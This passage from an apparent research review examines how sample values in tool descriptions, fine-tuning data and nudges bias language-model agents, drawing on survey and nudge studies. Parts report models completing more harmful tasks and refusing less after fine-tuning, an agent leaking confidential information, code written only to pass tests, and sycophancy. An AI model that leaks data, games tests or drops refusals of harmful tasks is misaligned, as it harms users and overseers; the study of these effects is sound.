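| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

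Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but part of this increase may reflect greater skill. A model that could barely use a website before training would have failed at harmful tasks too. Refusals are a better test of willingness, and they fell for all five models tested on code but only one of the three tested on web tasks.

The first few tokens of a response partly explain the drop in refusals. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by the Llama model on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probabilities to openings that began to carry out the task, like those in the demonstrations. When the researchers forced its responses to begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used a language model to search for better openings. These raised refusal rates by an average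 of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks, but reduced success on ordinary tasks by only 1.8%.

Tool-calling datasets can create a milder version of the same habit. Lin and colleagues found that as small models got better at making calls, they got worse at recognising when no tool was suitable. They therefore added 7,500 examples in which the correct response was to make no call. In their experiments, the best overall balance came when such examples made up about 10% of the data.

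Greenstein and colleagues also included incomplete requests, such as one to book a flight from Paris without a destination, for which the correct response was again to make no call. These demonstrations are directly relevant to example bias because an agent that makes no call when a required value is missing has no need to copy that value from a sample. The results combine incomplete requests with vague remarks such as "How are you?", so they do not show how well the model learned to withhold calls when a value is missing.

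### Features that a filter misses

Developers can only correct a feature of fine-tuning data if somebody has noticed it. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 tool-call sequences, then tested it in a scenario where an agent could leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. The rate rose to 24.9% after training on sequences that included harmful actions, such as slowing down another agent's process, and to 24.6% after training on sequences with the harmful actions removed.

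Sequences that were harmless from the start also increased leaking, to 15.5% when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them and 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them for the same tasks. ToolACE, which other researchers created, raised it to 7.3%. Something in the remaining calls must have affected the model, but Dixit could not tell whether it was the wording of names and arguments or the order and choice of calls.

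The exact rates may not generalise, because the experiment used one model and a single prompt for the leaking scenario, and the trained models showed no scheming in other tests. But the result suggests that checking each demonstration for bad actions can miss features that influence an agent. Unusually many 30-minute events, at least, would be easy to detect by counting.

### Inoculation prompting

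A developer who can describe an unwanted habit but cannot easily remove it from the data can instead change the training prompts. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the habit during training, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered almost entirely in English, but often still in capitals.

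The training loss suggests why this might work. Suppose a model gives the demonstrated value a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.92, and training pushes the probability up strongly. If an instruction in the prompt has already raised it to 0.98, the loss is only 0.02 and the model has little left to learn. Tan and colleagues explain it similarly: a trait the prompt has made unsurprising puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The instruction has to describe the trait. In their tests on insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention the flaw didn't protect the model.

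Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a feature closer to an incidental one. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and all others had low ones. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. When they added an instruction, only during training, to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambiance, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost because of the false pattern. Instructions about an unrelated feature worked much worse.

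The method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on excessive agreement with users, changing the first word of the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing instructions that strongly produce the unwanted trait in the model before training. In four of their five comparisons, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how much it later helped, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90.

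Neither group tested the method on tool arguments, and it could backfire with `create_event`. A developer might add "Use 30 minutes if the user gives no length" to the 900 demonstrations with that duration and leave the other 100 unchanged. When Tan and colleagues similarly inoculated only the Spanish half of their Spanish and French data, the model reliably responded in French. The calendar agent might therefore start booking 45 minutes for everything. Inoculation seems better suited to a trait the developer wants to suppress altogether than to a choice among several acceptable values.

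Wichers and colleagues also found that a worked example can serve as the inoculation. In a coding experiment, one of the most effective prompts contained an example of code written only to pass the given test. Including a 30-minute sample call in the training prompts might therefore make the model less likely to learn a general habit of choosing 30. But the model might then learn to copy the sample, as the models trained on similar examples did in *Contrast Matters*. Its bias would then depend on the example in the next tool description.

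Later prompts can also bring an inoculated trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that this happened more when a prompt's internal activity resembled that of the training prompts, while similarity of wording was a weaker predictor. The results are correlational and cover two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a version of the method that also trains on prompts not calling for the trait. Leaving out either of two kinds of negated prompt made the trait appear more where it was unwanted. A calendar agent inoculated against 30-minute bookings could therefore return to them when a tool description includes a 30-minute sample, so a developer would need to test it with the documentation it will use.

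## What survey research found about examples in questions

Survey researchers were dealing with example bias long before language models had tool descriptions. A questionnaire, like a tool description, goes to many readers who can't ask its author what it means. An example can show them what kind of answer to give, but it may also influence which answer they choose. Researchers can test this by randomly giving people different versions of a question. They have run fewer of these experiments than the popularity of examples would suggest, and mostly in the United States, but some were very large.

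Examples seem to affect survey answers in three main ways. They can clarify or widen the meaning of a category, remind people of things they would have left out, or draw attention to some answers and away from others. Each effect leads to a prediction about `create_event`. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on agents, and they could fail because language models differ from survey respondents.

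### How people answer a question

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022) divide answering a survey question into four stages. Respondents interpret the question (comprehension), search their memory for relevant information (retrieval), combine what they find (judgement), and fit the result to the available answers (response). Someone asked about daily television viewing has to decide whether a film on a laptop counts, recall some recent evenings, estimate an average, and tick a box such as "1 to 1½ hours". According to the paper, examples mostly affect comprehension and retrieval.

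Schaeffer and Presser note in *The Science of Asking Questions* (2003) that other models have more or fewer stages, and Martin cautions in *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (2006) that little research has shown people actually going through such a sequence. The stages are still useful for identifying where an example might have its effect. To fill in `duration_minutes`, an agent likewise has to interpret the argument, find any relevant information in the prompt, choose a length and write it as a whole number, though it may not do these in separate steps either.

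Understanding a question takes more than knowing the literal meaning of its words. Martin draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of the unspoken rules of conversation, in which people assume that what others tell them is relevant and as informative as it needs to be, but no more so. Respondents who assume this about a questionnaire treat everything in it as being there for a reason. They try to answer the question they think its writer meant to ask, and if the subject is unfamiliar, they construct a plausible meaning from the wording and context.

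Respondents even draw conclusions from the range of answers offered. Martin describes an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues on daily television viewing. One group's scale ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", while another's ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". People with the higher scale reported watching much more, presumably because many took the middle of the scale to be the average. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes a similar result for social media, where people given a scale of low frequencies reported less use.

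A careful reasoning model might read documentation this way, and it would then take the 30 minutes and "public" in the sample call as signs of what is normal.

But by convention, sample values in software documentation are often placeholders. Programmers know this, so they don't take "San Francisco" in Anthropic's weather example to mean that the tool is mainly for that city. A model trained on a lot of documentation may have learned to ignore such values too. It's unclear which convention a model follows when a sample value looks realistic and the user hasn't supplied one.

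### Clarifying or widening a category

The clearest evidence that examples can clarify a question comes from the US census. In 1990, the question on Hispanic origin had boxes for Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban, and one for other groups with a space to write in the name. The form listed six examples next to this space: Argentinean, Colombian, Dominican, Nicaraguan, Salvadoran and Spaniard. The Census Bureau removed these examples for the 2000 census.

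GAO's *Decennial Census* (2003), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the Census Bureau wanted a shorter, more readable form that more people would return. The counts for Dominicans and some other groups came out lower than expected. The Bureau had tested whether removing the examples would harm the overall Hispanic count that federal rules required, and had found that it wouldn't. It had not designed any of its tests to measure the effect on individual groups.

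An experiment during the 2000 census provided some of the missing evidence. The Bureau mailed a 1990-style form to 10,500 households and the new form to about 15,000. Martin (2006) set out two predictions in *The Effects of Questionnaire Design on Reporting of Detailed Hispanic Groups*. If the examples had helped people understand how specific an answer the Bureau wanted, the old form should produce more reports of every specific group, including groups it didn't mention. If the examples had reminded people of the groups listed, the old form should produce more reports of those six groups but fewer of the others.

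| Answers from people who identified as Hispanic | 1990-style form, with examples | 2000 form, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Group with its own box | 73.2% | 70.3% |
| Group given as an example on the old form | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Any other specific group | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| General term, such as "Hispanic" or "Latino" | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Nothing, or an unusable answer | 5.0% | 7.3% |

Overall, 93% of Hispanics named a specific group on the old form and 81% on the new one. People reported groups that appeared on neither form about twice as often with the examples, which supports the first prediction. Without examples, the instruction "Print group" was vague, and many people wrote only "Hispanic", "Latino" or "Spanish".

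The answer "Spaniard" looks more like copying. It accounted for 3.3% of answers on the old form and 0.3% on the new one. Some of the people who wrote it might otherwise have written "Spanish", which the Bureau counted as a general term. Together, the other five example groups rose only from 6.1% to 7.8%, which could be due to chance.

The forms also differed in wording, layout and question order. More people reported being Mexican on the old form, although both forms had the same Mexican box, so the examples probably weren't the only cause of the differences in answers.

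*Results of the 2003 National Census Test of Race and Hispanic Questions* (Martin, Sheppard and colleagues, 2007) describes a test that separated these causes. In 2003, the Bureau sent eight versions of the form to about 160,000 households, and about two-thirds replied. Clearer wording and examples both reduced general answers, but clearer wording reduced them more. Rewording the question, mainly to ask about a person's "origin", reduced general answers from 18.1% to 9.6% of Hispanics. Among the forms with the new wording, the rate was 9.5% without examples and 6.9% with them.

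The test also added examples to the question on race. Among Asian and Pacific Islander respondents, the share of general answers such as "Asiatic" fell from 3.0% to 1.5%. Reports of the example groups, including Hmong, Thai and Fijian, rose only from 6.3% to 6.8%. Martin and colleagues conclude that the examples helped people understand the question without steering them towards those groups. However, the margin of error allows for a rise of more than two percentage points, which would be large for groups this small.

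Examples can also show where a category ends. *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions* (Tourangeau, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on whether examples help people decide if a borderline answer to a question about ethnicity is acceptable. Two more experiments, on ethnicity and wine, tested whether examples suggest features that an answer should have. An unusual example might widen a category, but it can also confuse people. *Face validity of the EQ health and wellbeing instrument (EQ-HWB)* describes interviews about a health questionnaire in Hong Kong. Most people found the examples helpful, but some objected to "working" as an example of a day-to-day activity because it seemed unlike the others.

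For `create_event`, the census results suggest that the example title "Design review" would lead agents to write short, descriptive titles without making them use "Design review" itself more often. A sample event called "Pick up dry cleaning" could also make the tool seem to have a wider purpose, so an agent might use the calendar for a personal reminder instead of replying that it had no suitable tool.

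These effects may be small in a current model, which has already learned what people put in calendars. The census examples had a vague instruction to clarify, whereas `duration_minutes` is fairly clear without an example. Census respondents also already know their answers, so a Salvadoran who understands the question can write "Salvadoran" whichever groups the form mentions. Clarifying `duration_minutes` can establish what kind of value an agent should enter, but not how long the call with Dana should be, because the user hasn't decided.

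### Reminding people of what they left out

Many survey questions ask people to report everything of a certain kind, such as all the dairy products they ate last week. An example in such a question can improve an answer by reminding someone of an item. Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2014) studied examples in questions about food in *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*. People reported eating more when the examples were often eaten foods than when they were rarely eaten ones.

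Atypical examples had more influence than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway. In a question about poultry, mentioning duck might remind someone that they ate it at Sunday lunch, while mentioning chicken would add little. An example should therefore raise the reported total most if people often eat the food but don't readily think of it as part of the category, as may be true of butter in a question about dairy products.

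The researchers also compared open questions, which people answered in their own words, with closed ones. People tended to leave foods out of their open answers, but were less likely to leave out foods that the question gave as examples. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that examples improve accuracy when they remind people of items they had forgotten or weren't sure they should include. That uncertainty has more to do with what the category means than with memory, and forgetting and uncertainty could both affect the same answer.

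A wider range of examples may help with other subjects too. Aizpurua and colleagues describe an experiment by Metzler and colleagues with university applicants in Germany. Adding many examples to four questions led them to report more physical symptoms, more sources of information about university and more challenges they expected there.

However, reminders of some items can make others harder to recall, an effect psychologists call part-set cuing. If people learn a list of words and then see some of them again, they remember fewer of the remaining words than they would without the reminders. Martin suggests that in a crime survey, mentioning a knife as an example of a weapon could make people less likely to think of poison or a bomb, and so less likely to recall an incident that involved one.

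*Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* applied this theory in a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers expected recall to improve when the examples were kinds of events that don't come to mind easily, and thought it might get worse when they were kinds that do. The results generally matched these expectations.

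Reminders can also change what people report without changing the total. In tests of new screening questions for the US crime survey, one version had more reminders of street crime and another emphasised activities around the home more. According to Martin, both produced the same overall rate of victimisation, but people who answered the street version reported more street crimes and many more crimes committed by strangers. This may be because the first incident a person recalls can block the recall of others, so early reminders have a lasting influence.

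The request about Dana concerns only one event, so the agent has little to leave out. Suppose a user asks the agent to add everything in a set of conference emails to the calendar. The emails mention several talks, a dinner, a train and a deadline for submitting slides. If agents respond to examples as people do, an agent that has seen the sample "Design review" would add the talks but might miss the deadline. A sample called "Submit expenses" would make the agent more likely to include the deadline, but it might then leave out the dinner.

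The human explanation can't apply directly to a language model, which has no episodic memory (memory of personal experiences). The emails are all in its prompt. But the sample is in the prompt too, and it could make similar events in the emails seem more relevant. An agent might therefore leave out the same events a person would, for a different reason. If the agent keeps notes about its user, the sample could also influence which words it searches for, and so which notes it finds.

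The finding about atypical examples also suggests that a 50-minute sample could change an agent's bookings a lot, while a 30-minute sample might change them very little because many agents would choose half an hour anyway. But a model might instead treat 50 minutes as a special case that doesn't apply to an ordinary call. Comparing common and unusual values would show which happens.

### Focusing on the examples

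In survey research, the focusing hypothesis is that examples in a question bias people towards reporting those examples. The examples may not make an answer longer or more complete, but the answer includes more of the items named in the question and fewer others. This is the survey effect closest to example bias in tool calls.

In *I Say, They Say*, Aizpurua, Park and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of examples in a telephone survey of 1,761 people in one US state. Interviewers asked people what else they were doing during the interview. One group heard the examples "watching TV or watching kids", another heard "walking or talking with someone else", and a third heard no examples. The groups reported the same number of activities on average, but people were more likely to report an activity if it was one of the examples they had heard.

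This study comes close to a swap test, since two of the groups received the same question with different examples. It also shows that examples can bias answers without making any of them false. Someone who is watching television while looking after a child and talking to a partner can truthfully report any of these activities, and the examples may determine which ones they mention.

The census question on ancestry suggests how large such an effect could be. "English" came first in the list of examples on the 1980 form but was left out in 1990, and the number of people who reported English ancestry fell by about 17 million. Reports of German, Cajun and French-Canadian ancestry rose sharply after the Bureau added these examples or made them more prominent. Because this was not an experiment, part of the change could have other causes, but ordinary population change seems unlikely to explain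 so large a fall in ten years.

Examples had a different effect on the Hispanic question, where they also increased reports of groups that weren't given as examples. Martin attributes this to most Hispanics having only one specific group to report, which they can remember without help once they understand the question. Most Americans could name several ancestries, and many may write down the first one on the list that applies to them.

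An underspecified request resembles the ancestry question because several answers apply and the sample tool call offers the agent one of them. Going by the survey evidence, changing the sample's duration from 30 to 45 minutes would lead the agent to book more 45-minute calls, but the same number of calls overall. The effect could be stronger in an agent than in a person, because the facts of a respondent's life limit their answers, while nothing comparable limits the length of a call that hasn't happened yet.

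Examples don't always attract answers in this way. In their European experiment, Aizpurua and colleagues asked 1,944 people in Estonia (730), Great Britain (685) and Slovenia (529) how much confidence they had in social media. About half, chosen at random, saw the words "like Facebook and Twitter" in the question. Of those who saw the examples, 28.7% had no confidence at all, compared with 23.7% of those who didn't, and 14.3% had quite a lot or a great deal, compared with 21.0%.

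Respondents then marked which of 15 listed platforms they had considered. People who had seen the examples were no more likely to mark Facebook or Twitter, and they marked about as many platforms as the others. These results did not support the focusing hypothesis. Nearly eight in ten people marked Facebook whether or not they had seen the examples, so there was little room for an increase. The list could also have prompted people to mark platforms they hadn't thought about when they answered the question.

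The other answers show a slight sign of focusing. People who had seen the examples were less likely to report considering Snapchat (30.5% against 37.3%) or an unlisted platform (19.3% against 26.0%). But with so many platforms to compare, two differences like these could easily arise by chance.

The examples' effect on confidence also varied by country and education. Most of the overall difference came from Slovenia, where fewer people used social media, and the examples made almost no difference in Estonia and Great Britain. They affected people with secondary education but not those with university degrees. Aizpurua and colleagues connect this with satisficing, the habit of giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible. Someone who is satisficing may consider only the examples.

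By analogy, small models, or models running without reasoning, might depend more on the sample call than larger ones do. The experiments on numerical anchoring support this only in part, since the answers of some capable models also shifted considerably. Satisficing may also be a poor explanation of a model's behaviour. A tired respondent can save effort by not searching their memory, but a model processes the whole description of `create_event`, including the allowed value "private", before it writes a call. If it still chooses "public" because of the sample, copying or a mistaken inference about what the developer wanted is a more likely cause than satisficing.

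## What nudge research shows about defaults and suggestions

An agent that picks a length for the call with Dana is making a choice, whereas most survey respondents are reporting a fact. Research on nudges deals with choices. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters what people choose without removing any option or changing the incentives much. The best-known nudge is a default, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. Another kind is a suggestion, which recommends one option and leaves the decision open.

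### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between having to opt in to an option and having to opt out. Where the choice was yes or no, making the option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied a great deal, with a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two.

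Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default saves the effort of deciding and of acting on the decision. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which is called implied endorsement. Or they may treat the default as something they already have, which makes it a reference point, so any alternative feels partly like a loss. *Default pull* adds inattention, since some people never notice they have a choice.

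Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate the three. They asked people to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap, inefficient light bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and would swap them for the other kind at no extra cost. 43.8% of people chose the inefficient bulbs when those were already fitted, compared with 20.2% when the efficient ones were.

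Before choosing, the participants listed their thoughts about the decision. They tended to list more points in favour of the bulbs already installed, and to list them earlier. These differences statistically accounted for the default's effect on choice. In a later experiment, the researchers found that controlling the order in which people listed their reasons could weaken this effect. Participants rated how much ease and the contractor's apparent preference had influenced their choice, but these ratings didn't predict whether they kept the default. However, swapping the bulbs was effortless in this scenario, and people may not know why they chose as they did.

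Other evidence supports implied endorsement. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, showing that defaults work partly because they reveal the attitudes of the policymakers who set them. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to involve endorsement, ease and the status quo. Defaults had larger effects when the design implied endorsement or made the option look like the status quo, while ease made no detectable difference. However, the coders judged from descriptions of the studies, and few studies varied how hard it was to opt out.

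### What an example shares with a default

The 30 in the sample call for `create_event` is not a default, because it never takes effect by itself. If the agent leaves out `duration_minutes`, the call is invalid, whereas someone who does nothing can still be enrolled in a pension plan. Copying the 30 also doesn't make the call easier to write, since writing 45 takes no more work. It might save the agent the effort of working out a suitable length, but it is doubtful that a language model has that motive.

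The sample could act as a reference point for an agent to a limited extent. The agent doesn't own a 30-minute meeting and loses nothing by booking a longer one. But a reasoning model that starts by noting the sample's 30 minutes may list reasons why half an hour suits a call before considering 45. If the order of its reasons matters as it did for the light bulbs, the model would be more likely to choose 30 minutes.

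Implied endorsement fits best, since an agent could take "public" in the sample call as the developer's advice. But a default supports that inference much more strongly, because somebody had to decide what should happen when a user expresses no preference, while a developer may type a sample value without making any such decision.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Defaults seem to be among the stronger nudges, but researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 450 effects from over 200 studies with more than two million participants. Each effect was measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, which is conventionally a small to medium effect. For defaults alone, the first version of the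 paper reported an average of 0.62, close to the 0.68 in an earlier analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

Such averages are too high if journals mostly publish the successes. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias but judged it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues judged it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). When they combined several statistical models that estimate the unpublished results, the overall average fell to 0.04.

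The title of their paper is stronger than its results for defaults. Defaults belong to a group of nudges that change the structure of a choice. The corrected average effect for this group was 0.12, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was almost exactly balanced between some average effect and none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the evidence leaned towards an effect. They also note that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

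*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 randomised trials, involving 23 million people, run by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Having every trial removed much of the guesswork about missing studies. The government nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

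Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the corrected average of nearly zero, pointing out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about as many nudges must be harmful as helpful, and harmful ones must be scarce in the literature because researchers left them unpublished. The data alone cannot distinguish this account from one with a lopsided curve, in which most nudges do little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire.

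Replication Index also calculates that the positive half of the curve fitted by Maier and colleagues' method has an average of 0.26. Discarding the negative half guarantees a positive average. The figure shows that the effects vary widely, but it doesn't help anyone predict which nudges will work.

In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) object to averaging such different interventions at all. The largest effect on food choices in the meta-analysis came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when servings were 50% larger. The most negative effect came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Averaging these two effects would not help anyone plan a third intervention. Simmons and colleagues consider it implausible that the true average is zero, partly because defaults have large effects on organ donation.

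The evidence that defaults affect choices is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large the effect typically is. Research on agents could have the same problems. An average "example bias" across meeting lengths, privacy settings and choices between tools would be hard to interpret. Effects found in scenarios built to reveal a bias may also be smaller in ordinary use.

### Telling people about a default

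*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, concludes that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it promotes. According to the review, it makes no difference whether people are told about the nudge, or whether they decide automatically or after deliberation. This suggests that people don't keep defaults only because they haven't noticed them.

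Disclosure may fail because it leaves the implied endorsement intact. Someone who learns that a pension plan is the default still has reason to think an expert chose it, and the disclosure might even confirm this. They would lose that reason if they learned that the choice was arbitrary or served the seller. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

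A heading such as "Example" above a sample call is already a partial disclosure. It shows that the values are illustrations, but not whether the developer chose them with care. The importance of existing wishes also suggests that a sample will have more influence when a request is underspecified. A user who wants a 45-minute call will probably ask for one, but if the request gives no length, the agent has no user preference to weigh against the sample.

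### The basket game

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested defaults and suggestions on AI agents. They adapted a game that Callaway and colleagues had used to study nudges in people, and compared eight models with the human players. The models played by calling tools, so the results are evidence about tool-calling agents, although the nudges were part of the game, not the tool descriptions.

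In each round, the player chooses from a table of baskets that hold different types of prize. The player can see what each type is worth but not how many of each a basket holds. These numbers range from 0 to 10 and average 5. Opening a box in the table reveals one number, and the player usually loses 2 points for it, so a good player opens just enough boxes to make a sensible choice. In the sample round in the instructions, A prizes are worth 23 points and B prizes 7. A player opens three boxes and chooses a basket with five As and four Bs, which earns 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 − 6 = 137 points.

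The researchers tested four kinds of nudge:

- In the default condition, the game offered the player one basket before any boxes were open. This was always the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value. A player who declined went on to play normally.
- In the suggestion condition, a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" appeared either at the start or after the player had chosen a basket.
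- In the highlighting condition, boxes for one type of prize cost 1 point to open instead of 3.
- In the optimal condition, six boxes were open from the start. The researchers used a mathematical model of human decision-making to pick three of them, so as to raise players' earnings as much as possible, and picked the other three at random.

The table gives the estimated rates for people and models under the first three nudges. For rounds without a default, it gives the share of players who chose the basket the game would have offered as the default.

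| What the player did | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket, no nudge | 51% | 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, most others near 51% |
| Chose the default basket, nudged | 88% | 89% to about 100% |
| Took an early suggestion | 37% | 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 99% (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Took a late suggestion | 34% | 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, above 34% for most |
| Opened a box for the highlighted prize first | 81% | 98% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, below 81% for most |

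GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time. This was a good strategy, because a player who can't yet see any numbers does well to accept the basket with the most prizes. The models earned about 179.5 points a round, close to the 183.6 available from optimal play, while people earned 174.9 with the default on offer and 160.9 without it. The result therefore shows that these models readily accepted a good default, but not how they would treat an arbitrary one.

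Early suggestions are more worrying. The game picked the suggested basket at random and revealed its largest number for free, so the suggestion gave some useful information but no evidence that the basket was the best. All eight models followed the suggestion more often than people did and earned less than people in these rounds. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned 171.4 points and people earned 171.0. With early suggestions, GPT-4o earned at most 158.9, while people earned 172.1.

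Some models were no more suggestible than people in some conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the default basket about as often as people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro normally declined the initial offer every time, but often chose the same basket after opening some boxes. Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini followed late suggestions less than half as often as people did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 43% wasn't significantly different from the human rate.

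Highlighting gave the most mixed results. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini opened a highlighted box first more often than people did, and the other models did so less often. Because highlighting came with a discount, some response to it is sensible, but people were better at ignoring the discount when the highlighted prize wasn't the most valuable one.

The optimal nudge mostly helped. People earned 174.5 points with it, compared with 162.7 when all six open boxes were random, and four of the models had a similar rise.

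Cherep and colleagues also tried two ways of making the models play more like people. Asking them to reason step by step had little effect on how many boxes most of them opened. Showing them records of 12 human games had a larger effect. In the default experiment, the number of boxes GPT-4o opened before choosing had been very different from the number people opened, and the records brought it much closer. Neither method removed the models' sensitivity to nudges.

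The human records are worked examples, and they changed what the agents did. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes accepted the default at the start of a round after seeing records that included people accepting it, but never did otherwise. This is one of the few results in nudge research that bears directly on examples. It isn't a swap test, because the records differed from the ordinary prompt in many ways and the researchers didn't compare them with equally valid records of people who always declined.

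### Newer agents in an online shop

The models in the basket game are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the game on current ones. But Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, ran a similar test on newer agents that use websites through a browser. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

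Each of 3,600 agents shopped for a meal with friends in a simulated grocery store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. For some agents, the store had preselected a product in every category. For others, a label marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The rest saw no nudge. Half of the nudged agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half on the other, so ordinary preferences between the products cancelled out. If the nudge had no effect, agents would have chosen the nudged product 50% of the time.

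Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% of the time with a high level of reasoning. But they chose the product with the satisfaction label more often with reasoning (98%) than without it (96%). Both nudges worked on all six models and affected agents more than they had affected people in the German experiment the study was based on.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the default from 84% to 48%, which eliminated the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the default every time, with or without reasoning. For the satisfaction label, reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 91% to 99%. Halimeh and colleagues found that, overall, defaults influenced the smaller models more and the label influenced the larger ones more, but they hadn't planned this comparison and treat it as tentative.

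A satisfaction label is evidence about quality, so an agent that follows it is probably doing what most users would want. A preselected box contains much less information, which may be why reasoning weakened its effect and strengthened the label's. The strong response to the label is still notable, because messages about what others do have a poor record of influencing people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers 89 studies on health behaviour, found no effect after correcting for publication bias. However, the settings are very different, and following a product rating is easier than changing a habit.

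The shop is more like an underspecified request than the basket game is. The user asks the agent to select its "preferred product" without giving any criteria, so either kind of pasta would be acceptable.

Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites could mark defaults and similar features in machine-readable form so that agents could recognise and discount them, but they didn't test this. The human evidence on disclosure gives some reason to doubt that it would work, and so does the basket game. The instructions explained exactly how the game selected the default, and most models still took it almost every time, although the explanation also gave them a good reason to accept it.

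### From suggestions to examples

"Consider basket 6" recommends an option for the round in progress. An agent can follow that suggestion because it thinks the speaker wants that option or knows something about the case. Cherep and colleagues suspect that sycophancy, a tendency to please users that models acquire in training, contributes to their results. The sample call for `create_event` illustrates a format, and its author wrote it before the request about Dana, so none of these explanations gives an agent a reason to book 30 minutes.

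Even the default in the basket game was an explicit recommendation. The instructions called it the "recommended basket", and the offer included a reason to take it. An agent also had to call a tool to accept the basket, whereas a pension default takes effect if the person does nothing. The result therefore mostly shows how agents respond to advice, which a sample call does not give.

Like all these nudges, examples make one option more prominent than equally acceptable alternatives. Prominence could account for part of the models' response, but the experiments cannot show how much, because the early suggestion named a basket, recommended it and revealed its best number all at once. A useful control would mention basket 6 without recommending it, for instance in a sentence about how to write a basket's number. If agents still chose basket 6 more often, the result would apply much more directly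 to sample calls.

The preselected groceries are more like a sample call, since the shop gave agents no reason to prefer them. But a preselected product stays in the order unless the agent removes it, so agents may keep it to avoid another click. Copying the 30 from a sample call doesn't save a step in this way, because the agent has to write it into its own call.

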